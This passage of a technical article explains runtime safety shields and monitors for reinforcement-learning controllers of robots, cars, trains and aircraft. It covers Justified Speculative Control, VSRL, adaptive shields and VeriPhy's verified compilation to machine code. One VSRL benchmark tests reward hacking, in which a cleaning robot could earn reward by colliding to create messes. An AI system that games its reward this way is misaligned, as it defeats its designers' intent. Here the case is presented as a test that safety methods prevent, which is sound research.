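Without a deadline, a shield can at least keep the machine out of states from which it can no longer finish. It could stop the drone from using so much battery that it can't reach its destination, but the controller still has to fly there. Assuming that the controller sometimes picks an allowed action at random can be enough to guarantee that it arrives, because it eventually tries the actions that lead to the goal.

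Jansen and colleagues' program instead lowers $\delta$ when the controller stops making progress. The shield then allows riskier actions, which can get the machine moving again, and the program restores the old value of $\delta$ once progress resumes.

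## What happens when the world departs from the model?

Every guarantee so far assumes that the plant moves as its model predicts. Mitsch and Platzer list several ways this can fail: parts break, sensor readings are uncertain, disturbances change what the motors do, and the model's author may have simplified the physics or assumed too much about how other drivers behave. A controller monitor cannot detect any of this, because it checks only the proposed action.

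### Comparing the motion with the model

A *plant monitor* checks the motion. After each control cycle it compares the state before the motion, the action and the state that the sensors now show. It passes if the model has a run that connects them. For the corridor robot, a literal reading of the equation $d' = -v$ gives

$$d^+ = d - v\,t^+ \ \wedge\ 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon$$

where $d$ and $d^+$ are the distances before and after the motion and $t^+$ is its duration. A robot that starts 60 cm from the obstacle and drives at 20 cm/s for 0.2 seconds should end up exactly 56 cm away.

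Any real robot would soon fail this test, since even a reading of 56.1 cm fails it. A useful plant monitor therefore accepts a region of end states around the predicted one. The region has to come from the model, so that the safety proof covers every state in it. The bounded disturbance in Fulton and Platzer's car model creates such a region. The monitor accepts a new state if a single disturbance within the bounds could have produced both the new speed and the new position.

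The car from the earlier example brakes at 6 m/s². If disturbances change that by at most 1 m/s² in either direction, then after braking from 10 m/s for half a second, the car should be moving at 6.5 to 7.5 m/s and have covered 4.125 to 4.375 metres. On ice, where the brakes might slow it at only 2 m/s², it would be moving at 9 m/s after 4.75 metres. Both values are outside the expected ranges, so the monitor's check would fail.

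The designer could widen the region to include ice by allowing disturbances of up to 4 m/s². But the proof would then have to assume the weakest braking on every road. At 10 m/s, the assumed stopping distance would rise from 10 metres to 25, so the controller monitor would become stricter.

The region can also be one-sided. For the corridor robot, only a distance shorter than predicted is dangerous, so a model could let the obstacle move away at any speed without weakening the proof.

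### Why the fallback loses its guarantee

A plant monitor can detect a departure from the model only after the unexpected motion has happened. By then, the machine may be in a state that no proof covers.

Suppose the car is 11 metres from an obstacle at 10 m/s. In the model with a disturbance of 1 m/s², it needs 10 metres to stop, so it satisfies the invariant and can fall back on its brakes. If the road is icy, it needs 25 metres and will hit the obstacle. The proof that braking is safe was correct, but it applies only when the brakes slow the car by at least 5 m/s².

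Mitsch and Platzer note that no safety guarantee is possible if the real plant can differ from the model without limit. A fallback keeps its guarantee only if the designer can bound the difference and the monitor starts the fallback early enough to allow for it. Such a bound is itself a looser model of the plant, and it can also be wrong. Without a bound, the monitor can still start the fallback as soon as it detects a departure from the model, but only as a best effort to reduce the danger. Bohrer and colleagues deliberately provoked such departures in tests of the corridor robot.

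The monitor also depends on sensor readings taken at separate moments, so it can miss a departure from the model between two readings unless the designer knows how fast the plant can stray. A patent application, *Runtime Model Validation for Partially-Observable Hybrid Systems* (2020), describes monitor conditions that allow for uncertain sensors and disturbed actuators, and fallback controllers that respond when those conditions are violated.

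### Justified Speculative Control

Fulton and Platzer proposed a different response in their 2018 paper on safe reinforcement learning. Their method, Justified Speculative Control (JSC), restricts the learner while the model fits and lifts the restriction when it does not. It uses a controller monitor $CM$ and a *model monitor* $MM$, which is a plant monitor that also checks the action. In each cycle, the learner chooses from the set

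$$
\begin{cases}
\{a \in A \mid CM(s_i, a)\} & \text{if } MM(s_{i-1}, a_{i-1}, s_i)\\
A & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

where $A$ contains all actions, $s_i$ is the current state, and $s_{i-1}$ and $a_{i-1}$ are the previous state and action. In the first cycle, $MM$ counts as true. The plant carries out the chosen action, and the learner updates its estimates from the result whether or not the restriction was in force. JSC is therefore a shield that switches itself off.

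The departure from proved actions is "speculative", and the failed model monitor is what justifies it.

The safety theorem assumes that the model has a dL safety proof and that the environment is *accurately modelled*, meaning that whenever *ctrl* permits an action, the environment's response is a possible run of *plant*. Under these conditions, every state the learner reaches is safe, both during and after training. The proof is the familiar induction, so it works for any learning algorithm.

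The theorem guarantees nothing after a real departure from the model, even if the model soon fits again. Suppose the car 11 metres from the obstacle brakes on a patch of ice for half a second and then reaches dry road. It is now 6.25 metres from the obstacle and moving at 9 m/s. The model describes dry road correctly, but the car needs 8.1 metres to stop there, so the controller monitor rejects every action, including braking. In the formal version of JSC, the learning process ends when no action is available, but the car would still be moving.

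A false alarm from JSC's model monitor lifts the restrictions on the learner even though the model is right, whereas a false alarm in an ordinary monitor replaces one safe action with another. The model monitor must therefore always pass when the model is accurate, which ModelPlex's simplifications do not ensure.

### The cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested JSC on a simulated car that follows another car. The state consists of the gap between the cars and their relative velocity. The follower may always brake, but it may hold its relative velocity only when that velocity is zero. Its guard on speeding up works like the one for the car described earlier.

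They trained one controller by Q-learning with JSC and another without it. They then started each finished controller from 12,848 initial states, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. A run could end in a crash, with the follower losing the car ahead, or with the follower keeping a steady distance. In a further experiment, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together with 5% probability, which the model does not allow. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

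| Environment | Learner | Crashes | Falls behind | Keeps steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fits the model | JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| fits the model | Q-learning alone | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% disturbances | JSC | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 5% disturbances | Q-learning alone | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

As the theorem predicts, JSC eliminated the crashes in the accurate model, mostly by falling behind. Fulton and Platzer write that JSC had fewer such outcomes, but their figures show more than five times as many. JSC kept a steady distance more often, but only from about 4% of the starting states, and neither controller had learned the task well.

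The small number of crashes with disturbances is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about how well the learner copes once the shield is off, because a follower that drops far back has plenty of room for a sudden shift of two units.

Fulton and Platzer also tried a version of JSC that rewards the learner, when the model monitor fails, for reducing the difference between the predicted and observed motion. The number of crashing starts fell from 3 to 2 with disturbances in 5% of steps, from 18 to 16 with disturbances in 25%, and from 41 to 34 with disturbances in 50%. The differences are consistent in direction but small, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

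### Exploring, braking or raising an alarm

A reasonable argument for lifting the restriction is that if the model is wrong, its list of permitted actions may be wrong too. When someone pushes an obstacle towards the corridor robot, the model permits only stopping, although reversing might avoid a collision. Stopping is also not an option for every system, since an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

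But the learner gains its freedom in situations where it has the least experience. A learner that is still training also tries some actions just to see what happens. And JSC treats all departures alike, so a distance reading slightly outside the expected region would let the robot drive at full speed towards an obstacle, even though the model is still nearly right and its restrictions would still be useful.

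Braking often reduces the impact speed even when it cannot prevent the collision. The car that starts braking on ice 11 metres from the obstacle hits it at about 7.5 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

A passive monitor leaves the response to someone else, who may act too late. Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, build such monitors for systems whose state the sensors only partly reveal. In their example, a car's sensor gives the same reading on an icy road as it does after the car has slid off the road. After one dry reading and one icy one, the probability that the car has slid off is 10%. After a second icy reading, it is about 59%. If the alarm threshold is 25%, a monitor can raise the alarm after two icy readings in a row.

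Their method proves that a monitor has no missed or false alarms for sequences of readings up to a fixed length. This proof also depends on a model, here the probabilities of ice and skidding.

For a car or a robot on the ground, braking and raising an alarm is the better default. Letting the learner choose freely makes more sense where stopping is impossible or dangerous, and where the learner has already trained in simulations that depart from the model. The cruise-control experiments do not show which response is better, because they never compare JSC with a monitor that brakes when the model fails. In their review, Fulton and Platzer describe switching to an unverified model as a last resort.

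### Keeping several models

A designer who is unsure which model fits the environment can use several. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set of models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. After each cycle, the program removes every model that contradicts the observed motion. The learner may take an action only if the controller monitors of all remaining models permit it.

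If one of the models is accurate, the machine never reaches an unsafe state. The accurate model always agrees with the observations, so the program never removes it, and every action has to pass that model's controller monitor. The single-model theorem then applies, even though the program may not yet have ruled out the other models.

Suppose a car has three models of its brakes, in which they slow it at 6, 4 or 2 m/s². From 10 m/s, the stopping distances are 8.3, 12.5 and 25 metres. At first the car has to obey the strictest model, which is the one with 2 m/s². Once it has braked for a cycle and slowed at 6 m/s², it can rule out the other two models and may drive closer to obstacles.

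Coasting would not have distinguished the three models, because they all predict the same motion when the brakes are off. Fulton and Platzer therefore describe an extension in which the learner chooses actions that will rule out at least one model. They add that even this does not always lead to the best set of models.

The accurate model may also be missing from the original set. The designer can enlarge the set with *verification-preserving model updates*, which change a model and its proof together. An update might add a disturbance to the car's equations, adjust the guard on acceleration and transform the old proof into a proof for the new model. The theorem then requires only that some sequence of updates leads from an original model to the accurate one.

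If observations rule out every model, the designer faces the same choice between exploring, braking and raising an alarm. Noise can cause this too, since one misleading reading may rule out the accurate model.

### When the state comes from a camera

The methods above assume the state is known, but many robots have to estimate it from images. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) introduces Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), which connects a controller monitor to an object detector, a neural network that finds objects in an image and estimates their positions.

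The team trained the detector before reinforcement learning began. This took only one picture of each safety-relevant object and one background. A program made the training images by pasting the objects onto the background in different positions and orientations. The learned controller receives the whole image, so it can pursue rewards that the detector doesn't recognize. The monitor checks the proposed action using only the detected positions. If it rejects the action, the program picks a permitted one uniformly at random.

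The monitor has to allow for the detector's error. In the paper's simplest example, a vehicle drives towards a fixed obstacle and the detector's error is at most $e/2$. If it misplaces both the vehicle and the obstacle by that much, the measured gap $g$ can be wrong by $e$. With speed $v$, maximum braking $B$ and decisions at most $T$ apart, the vehicle may choose acceleration $a$ only if

$$2B(g - e) > v^2 + (a + B)(aT^2 + 2Tv)$$

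This check subtracts $e$ from the gap, then makes the usual comparison with the distance needed to finish the cycle and stop. At 10 m/s, with $B = 6$ m/s² and $T = 0.5$ s, a vehicle needs a gap of about 13.3 metres plus $e$ to coast.

Hunt and colleagues prove that VSRL keeps the machine safe during training under four assumptions:

1. The detector places every safety-relevant object within a known distance of its true position, and the designer knows the maximum number of such objects.
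2. The machine starts in a safe state, and after any sequence of safe actions it still has a safe action available.
3. The model of the plant includes every change in the detected positions that can occur.
4. The model of the controller likewise includes everything the controller's actions can do to those positions.

"Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning" proves that if a learning algorithm converges to the best policy in an environment, then adding the paper's method, VSRL, makes it converge to the best safe policy.

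Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild, but the ones about the detector and the plant are demanding. A detector that misses a pedestrian violates the detector assumption, however accurately it locates the pedestrians it finds. The plant assumption applies to detected positions rather than true ones. If the detector's error changes between images, a parked car will appear to move, and no run of a model with a fixed obstacle matches that motion.

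VSRL also omits the model monitor that JSC used, so if an assumption fails while the machine is running, it keeps enforcing the same rules with no sign that they no longer apply.

The team compared VSRL with ordinary PPO in four simulated environments. One is a simple game of collecting Xs and avoiding Os, and another is a cruise-control task. In the third, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The fourth tests *reward hacking*, in which a learner earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. The robot earns reward for cleaning up small messes, and hitting an obstacle creates new messes to clean up. The table gives the final reward and the number of unsafe actions during training, as medians of at least four runs:

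| Environment | PPO: reward | PPO: unsafe actions | VSRL: reward | VSRL: unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xs and Os | 10.5 | 7,500 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 13,983 | 967 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal | 0.233 | 3,733 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Cleaning up messes | −0.25 | 3,819 | −0.225 | 0 |

Enforcing safety reduced reward very little, and in cruise control the protected learner did much better than the unprotected one. Both learners performed poorly on the last two tasks, so those results are weaker evidence that VSRL preserves good performance. The images were also simple drawings of objects that the detector had been trained on. The assumption that the detector is accurate would be much harder to meet with street scenes.

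### Learning the model's parameters while running

A short list of models can only roughly describe a quantity that varies continuously, such as the slope of a railway line. Feng and colleagues instead put unknown quantities into the dL model and prove safety for any true bounds on them. A program tightens the bounds as measurements arrive, so the shield (a runtime monitor in the sense used here) becomes more permissive without a new proof.

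In one of their examples, a train has to stop before a given point on a hilly track. The slope adds an unknown acceleration $f(x)$ at position $x$. The designer knows only that $f$ never exceeds a limit $F$ and changes by at most $k$ per metre. With brakes of 4 m/s² and $F = 3$ m/s², a fixed shield has to assume that the train slows by only 1 m/s², so stopping from 30 m/s would take 450 metres. If measurements showed that the slope added at most 0.5 m/s² along the way, the stopping distance would drop to about 129 metres.

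The proof requires the usual facts about the invariant and the available actions. It also requires that better information never turns a safe state into an unsafe one and that every rule for computing bounds is correct. Feng and colleagues' four case studies produced 32 proof obligations. KeYmaera X could prove 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

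### Bounds from noisy measurements

Each measurement of the slope contains random noise with a known standard deviation $\sigma$. A measurement $\omega_i$ at position $x_i$ also says less about the slope at $x$ the farther apart the two positions are. Feng and colleagues combine measurements with weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. For normally distributed noise, the upper bound is

$$\bar f = \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\omega_i + k\,|x - x_i|\big) + \sigma z_\alpha \sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

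where $\alpha$ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong, and $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations that noise exceeds with that probability.

For $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, $z_\alpha$ is about 5.6. With $\sigma = 1$ m/s², a single measurement would add a margin of 5.6 m/s², which is useless because the slope adds at most 2.5 m/s². Averaging 100 measurements reduces the margin to 0.56 m/s². But on a track whose slope changes quickly, many of those measurements would be taken too far away to be useful, so a few recent ones may give a tighter bound.

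Every such estimate uses part of a *safety budget*, the total probability of error that the designer will accept. An estimate with $\alpha = 10^{-8}$ subtracts $10^{-8}$ from the budget. When too little remains, the program skips the estimate and keeps the old bounds.

A separate *inference policy* decides when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements. It can be a neural network trained along with the controller. It needs no verification, because a poor choice only makes the bounds looser.

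This is true only if the inference policy has no access to the measured values. Suppose it made ten estimates, each with a 1% chance of being too low, and then counted only the lowest against the budget. The chance that the lowest is too low would be $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or almost 10%. Feng and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, the practice of running many statistical tests and reporting only the favourable ones. The inference policy can use information about which measurements exist and where the machine took them, but it has to choose their weights before it receives the results.

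The program also uses each measurement in at most one control cycle. A measurement affects the bounds, which affect the actions the shield allows and therefore the next state. An inference policy could use the next state to learn something about the measured value and pick out favourable measurements.

### The theorem and the crash results

Feng and colleagues prove that if the initial bounds are true and the invariant holds at the start, a run with safety budget $\beta$ remains safe at every step with probability at least $1 - \beta$. The chance that at least one estimate is wrong is no more than the sum of their individual chances of being wrong, which cannot exceed $\beta$. If all the bounds are true, the dL proof guarantees safety. The guarantee holds for runs of any length because the machine can continue safely with its last bounds after using up the budget.

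One case study is a task based on ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The learner controls the vertical acceleration of an aircraft that will meet an intruder in 40 seconds. It must keep enough vertical distance from the intruder at that moment while straying as little as possible from its planned altitude. Some intruders follow the collision-avoidance rules and never accelerate towards the learner's altitude, while others may do anything within their physical limits.

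A fixed shield has to treat every intruder as uncooperative. The adaptive shield can use two independent pieces of evidence, a radio call and an analysis of the intruder's path, to judge whether the intruder is compliant. Each has a probability of $10^{-4}$ of wrongly marking an uncooperative intruder as compliant, which exceeds the budget of $10^{-7}$ per encounter. The probability that both are wrong is $10^{-8}$, which is within the budget.

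The table shows average returns after training, and the number of crashes for learners without a shield. Each figure is a mean over three training runs. Learners with either kind of shield never crashed in training or testing.

| Task | Return: no shield | Return: adaptive | Return: fixed | Training crashes, no shield | Test crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one fixed track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
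| Train, varied tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Train, varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot looking for a bridge | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

In the aircraft task, the adaptive shield removed the crashes with almost no loss of return. The unshielded learner crashed in about one in ten encounters in both training and testing. With the adaptive shield, the theorem limits the probability of any crash in the roughly 10,000 training encounters to about 0.1%.

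Adaptive shields have a different benefit in the bridge task, where a robot has to cross a river at night by a bridge whose position it does not know. With a fixed shield, the robot can never cross, because the bounds on the bridge's position never become tight enough. With an adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

The size of the budget also matters. For the train with the noisy sensor, a budget of 10% per episode led to 124 crashes in training, while a budget of 0.1% led to an average of 0.3. In the aircraft task, raising the budget from $10^{-7}$ to 10% increased the return from 6.6 to 10.1 without any crashes. Part of that increase may come from a reward bonus for every step after the learner has identified the intruder as compliant.

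All of this happened in simulations that satisfied the shield's assumptions. The theorem requires the real plant to match the model for some value of the unknown quantities, and the noise to have the stated distribution. A sensor that always reads 1 m/s² too low would violate the second condition. Averaging 100 of its readings would reduce the calculated margin to 0.56 m/s² but leave the error at 1 m/s². The shield would then let the train accelerate when it could no longer stop in time.

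## How does verified compilation carry the safety proof to the machine code?

The theorems so far are about models, but machine code controls a robot's motors. VeriPhy, the toolchain used for the corridor robot, generates that code from a model that has been proved safe. Further proofs show that the model's safety carries over to the code.

### Three gaps between the model and the program

Bohrer and colleagues built VeriPhy to bridge three gaps. One is between the real numbers in the model and the 32-bit words in the robot's program. The model's distances and speeds can be arbitrarily large and precise, but a 32-bit word can take only about 4.3 billion different values.

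Another gap is that the model leaves open the robot's speed and the number of control cycles. The machine code has to send the motors one particular speed and, after each cycle, either continue or stop.

The equation of motion also doesn't fully match the physical world. In the model, the distance shrinks at exactly the rate $v$, but no program can make a real robot do that or prevent someone from pushing the obstacle.

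VeriPhy handles the arithmetic and the open choices by proof. It cannot do the same for the physics, so the generated program checks the observed motion with a plant monitor. On the way to machine code, the controller goes through four versions:

| Version | Numbers | Choices | Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| sandbox in dL | real numbers | open | KeYmaera X |
| the same sandbox, reinterpreted | intervals between machine words | open | Isabelle/HOL |
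| CakeML program | intervals between machine words | settled | HOL4 |
| machine code | intervals between machine words | settled | HOL4 |

Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 are general-purpose theorem provers, and CakeML is a programming language with a verified compiler. For each row after the first, a theorem shows that the version in that row behaves only in ways that the version above it allows. So if the sandbox in the top row is safe, the machine code in the bottom row is safe too, under the assumptions stated in the theorems.

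### From the model to a sandbox

KeYmaera X first checks the safety proof of the original model. It then derives the controller monitor from the model, and VeriPhy builds the monitor into a new dL program, the *sandbox*:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\textit{sandbox} \equiv\ & x := *;\ ?\textit{init};\\
&\big(\,x^+ := \textit{extCtrl}(x);\\
&\quad (?\textit{ctrlMon}(x,x^+)\ \cup\ x^+ := \textit{fallback}(x));\\
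&\quad x := x^+;\\
&\quad x^+ := *;\ ?\textit{plantMon}(x,x^+);\ x := x^+\,\big)^*
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line reads the starting state and checks the initial condition. In each cycle, the unverified controller *extCtrl* proposes an action. The sandbox either confirms that the action passes the controller monitor or uses the fallback, and the motors carry out the result. The last line gives the variables arbitrary new values, which represent the next sensor readings, and checks them with the plant monitor.

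For the corridor robot, the plant monitor is

$$0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon \ \wedge\ d^+ \ge v(\varepsilon - t^+)$$

This is much looser than the exact equation of motion, since it requires only that the new reading arrived in time and that the robot has enough room to continue at its present speed until the end of the longest possible cycle. In the earlier example of 0.2 seconds at 20 cm/s, the model predicts a distance of 56 cm, but the monitor accepts any distance of at least 0.4 cm. An obstacle that had jumped 30 cm closer would not trigger the monitor. The safety proof still holds in that case, because the robot bases its next decision on the new distance.

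KeYmaera X then proves the safety theorem for the sandbox:

$$\textit{init} \rightarrow [\textit{sandbox}]\ \textit{safe}$$

The proof is the familiar induction, except that the plant monitor now ensures that the invariant holds again when the next cycle begins.

A failed test discards the run, so the theorem does not cover what happens after a plant violation. The theorem also covers only the moments when the sensors take readings, because those readings replace the differential equation. Between readings, safety still depends on the robot moving as the original model describes.

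### Checking the proof again in Isabelle/HOL

The next step is to prove that dL formulas keep their meaning when a computer evaluates them with machine words. Isabelle/HOL can express this theorem because researchers had already defined the meaning of dL in it. KeYmaera X supports proofs within dL but not proofs about what dL formulas mean, so it cannot express the theorem.

The Isabelle/HOL proof would then depend on a theorem from a different prover. Bohrer and colleagues therefore extended KeYmaera X to export a *proof term*, a complete record of the proof's steps, and wrote a checker for proof terms. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that if the checker accepts a proof term and the facts of real arithmetic in it are true, then the conclusion is true. A faulty step in KeYmaera X can therefore produce a false theorem only if the checker is also wrong or one of those arithmetic facts is false.

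The sandbox proofs are about 200,000 steps long, and the team estimated that checking one inside Isabelle/HOL would take days. They translated the checker into HOL4 by hand and compiled it with CakeML. The compiled checker checked the corridor robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.

### Calculating with intervals

A machine word cannot represent most real numbers exactly. VeriPhy therefore stores each value as an interval $[l, u]$ that contains the true value and has machine words as its endpoints. To add two intervals, the program adds the lower endpoints and the upper endpoints separately. Bohrer and colleagues prove that the interval calculated for an expression always contains the expression's true value.

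A comparison can then have three results. For $\theta_1 < \theta_2$, where the two sides have the intervals $[l_1, u_1]$ and $[l_2, u_2]$, the result is

$$
\begin{cases}
\text{true} & \text{if } u_1 < l_2\\
\text{false} & \text{if } l_1 \ge u_2\\
\text{unknown} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The first three of the table's four comparisons come from Bohrer and colleagues' slides, which place $\pi$ in $[3,4]$ and $e$ in $[2,3]$. In the last one, $x$ is in $[1,2]$ and $y$ is in $[0,1]$.

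| Comparison | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi < e$ | [3, 4] | [2, 3] | false |
| $\pi < e + 3$ | [3, 4] | [5, 6] | true |
| $\pi < e + 1$ | [3, 4] | [3, 4] | unknown |
| $x < x + y$ | [1, 2] | [1, 3] | unknown |

In the last row, the intervals leave both answers possible, because the comparison is true if $y$ is 1 and false if $y$ is 0. In the third row, $\pi$ is less than $e + 1$, but the intervals are too wide to show it.

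The result can be unknown even when a comparison holds for every possible value. For example, if $x$ is in $[1,2]$ and $y$ is exactly 1, then $x$ is always less than $x + y$. But the program compares $[1,2]$ with $[2,3]$ without taking into account that $x$ is the same on both sides. Both intervals contain 2, so the result is unknown.

A monitor combines several comparisons. If one part is unknown, "A and B" is still false when the other part is false, and "A or B" is still true when the other part is true. Otherwise, an unknown part makes the whole formula unknown.

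Suppose the corridor robot's sensor shows 6 cm and could be wrong by 3 cm in either direction, so the distance is in $[3, 9]$. The comparison with the threshold of 5.5 cm is then unknown. The monitor's result still depends on the proposed speed:

| Proposed speed | Distance at least 5.5 cm? | Speed within limits? | Speed zero? | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm/s | unknown | true | false | unknown |
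| 30 cm/s | unknown | false | false | false |
| 0 cm/s | unknown | true | true | true |

The program executes the proposed action only if the monitor's result is true. If the result is false or unknown, the program uses the fallback. This follows the sandbox's rules because the fallback branch has no test and is always available.

Further theorems connect the interval results to the real numbers. If a formula evaluates to true or false with intervals, it has the same truth value with real numbers, but a result of "unknown" leaves that truth value undetermined. For whole programs, every run of the sandbox with intervals corresponds to a run with real numbers, which is safe by the sandbox theorem.

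These theorems assume that the true values lie within the intervals that the sensors supply. VeriPhy's generated program sets both ends of each interval to the sensor's reading, which treats the sensor as exact. The GoPiGo3's distance sensor can be off by 3 cm, so the real robot doesn't strictly satisfy this assumption. In the experiments, a margin of about 3 cm allowed for sensor and motor errors. Bohrer and colleagues note that wider intervals could include the sensor's uncertainty in the proof. If the intervals extended 3 cm either side of the reading, the robot would have to stop at any reading below 8.5 cm.

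### Numbers that are too large

Machine words are also limited in size. On typical processors, adding 1 to the largest signed 32-bit number, 2,147,483,647, gives the smallest, −2,147,483,648. Because of this *overflow*, a program can be unsafe even when the safety rule it implements is correct.

A car can check whether it is able to stop before an obstacle at distance $d$ by testing $2bd > v^2$, where $b$ is its braking deceleration. If the program stores speed in millimetres per second, a car at 50 m/s has $v = 50{,}000$ and $v^2$ = 2.5 billion. A signed 32-bit word cannot hold a number that large, so the processor would store about −1.8 billion instead, and the test would pass however close the obstacle was.

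VeriPhy avoids this with *saturation*. The program calculates each result in 64 bits and checks whether it fits into 32. If it does not, the program replaces it with a special value for positive or negative infinity. For the car, the upper end of the interval for $v^2$ would be infinite, so the test could not come out true and the car would brake.

The corridor robot's numbers are far from the limit. Its program measures distance in micrometres, speed in millimetres per second and time in milliseconds, so the threshold $\varepsilon V$ is $220 \times 250 = 55{,}000$ micrometres. The largest distance in the experiments, 75 cm, fits into 20 bits.

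### Settling the open choices in CakeML

The sandbox now has arithmetic that a computer can carry out, but it still contains open choices. The CakeML program settles each of them:

| Open choice in the sandbox | What the program does |
|---|---|
| starting values and sensor readings | calls functions that read the constants and the sensors |
| proposed action | calls the unverified controller |
| proposed action or fallback | uses the proposed action only if the controller monitor is definitely true |
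| number of repetitions | asks an external function whether to stop, for example because the battery is empty |

The controller and the drivers for sensors and motors are separate programs. A developer can write them in another language and connect them through short pieces of C code that VeriPhy supplies. The proof assumes that these external functions meet their specification, about 150 lines of HOL4. For example, the sensor function has to return the actual state of the world.

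Timing needs care because CakeML automatically reclaims unused memory, which is called *garbage collection*, and this could delay a decision if it happened at an unpredictable moment. At 25 cm/s and 6 cm from the obstacle, a cycle of 0.25 seconds instead of 0.22 would be long enough for a collision.

The program therefore forces a full garbage collection in every cycle, which makes the running time more predictable. The overhead is negligible because each cycle uses little memory. Regular collection makes a missed deadline less likely but does not rule it out. If a cycle takes too long, the plant monitor detects it at the next reading, because $t^+ \le \varepsilon$ is then false.

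If the plant monitor returns false or unknown, the program exits the loop, reports a plant violation and hands control back to the developer's code for a best-effort response.

Bohrer and colleagues prove that the CakeML program implements the interval sandbox, assuming that the stop function eventually ends the loop. If the initial condition fails, the program does nothing. Otherwise, it either runs as the sandbox allows until it receives the stop signal, or it reports a violation the first time the plant monitor does not clearly pass.

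### From CakeML to machine code

A compiler translates the source program into instructions for a particular processor. A translation error would be hard to find, since the source program would still be correct. A *verified compiler* comes with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the source program does.

CakeML's compiler correctness theorem applies to all programs with well-defined semantics, as *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) points out. However, the machine code may run out of memory and exit early, because the language's definition sets no memory limit.

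The compiler must itself be compiled, and an ordinary compiler could introduce errors into it. *Computational Logic* (2017) explains that CakeML's developers avoided this by translating the compiler into CakeML and compiling it inside HOL4, so the theorem prover checked each step down to the binary file.

Applying CakeML's theorem to the sandbox program extends the previous result to the machine code. The final corollary then combines the whole chain. Suppose that:

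- the dL model has a safety proof, and the initial condition holds at the start;
- the sensors, motors and other external functions behave as specified;
- the compiler theorem's own assumptions about the machine hold;
- the program stops on request, without having run out of memory or reported a plant violation.

Then the robot's real state at the end of the run is safe. Because the stop signal may come after any cycle, the result applies to runs of any length.

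The controller appears in this list only as an external function, and the specification allows it to propose any action, so it can be a neural network.

The drivers are more of a concern, because a faulty sensor driver can violate the assumption about external functions. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes Pancake, a language for writing verifiable drivers. Its compiler reuses the lower stages of the CakeML compiler, which produce machine code for six processor architectures. The Pancake compiler's correctness theorem has a similar condition, that the compiled program has enough stack space.

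### Tests on the robot and in simulation

Bohrer and colleagues tested the generated program on the GoPiGo3. The robot started at rest 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight towards it at a set speed of 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. A correct controller held that speed while it was safe to do so, then stopped the robot. With the faulty controller described earlier, the fallback took over at about 4.6 cm and the robot stopped at about 2.6 cm. The team also ran the program with a simulated plant, which let them disturb the sensor and make the obstacle move adversarially. The table shows the results without controller faults.

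| Setting | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| real robot | correct controller, fixed obstacle | stopped close to the obstacle without violating the monitor |
| real robot | obstacle moves closer | stopped before reaching it |
| real robot | obstacle moves away | followed it and stopped near its final position |
| simulation | small sensor disturbance | plant monitor passed and the robot stayed safe |
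| simulation | large disturbance or malicious obstacle | plant monitor reported a violation and the fallback took over |

The results for the last row are not entirely clear. Bohrer and colleagues write that the fallback kept the simulated robot safe after plant violations, but in the caption of their plot they describe these runs as collisions caused by the environment. The theorem allows either outcome after a plant violation.

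The experiments show that the compiled program is fast and precise enough for this robot, and that its monitors do not interrupt a correct controller unnecessarily. There were too few experiments to estimate how often the robot would fail. The laser sensor detects only about 94% of obstacles under typical indoor conditions, and neither monitor can react to an obstacle that the sensor misses.

The team also generated sandboxes for a train controller and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration. According to the project page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, they later ran generated code in the AirSim simulator. Follow-up work put the method on a new logical foundation to make it more robust and extend it to more kinds of model.

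### How often compilers produce wrong code

Verified compilation is worth the effort only if ordinary compilers make mistakes that matter. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports one that could easily affect a safety monitor, which consists mostly of numerical comparisons. A version of the widely used compiler GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, mistranslated a function that tested whether 1 was greater than 255. The compiled function returned true, even with all optimizations switched off.

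The team found such errors with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result under the C standard. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared their outputs. If one executable's output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes more than 325 bugs reported over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Some of these compilers were in routine use for safety-critical embedded systems.

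Wrong code was still rare. In a test with a million random programs, the newest version of GCC mistranslated about 0.005% of them and the newest version of LLVM about 0.0002%. For a program as short as the corridor robot's monitor, the risk from a mature compiler is therefore small. But testing doesn't prove that a particular program was compiled correctly.

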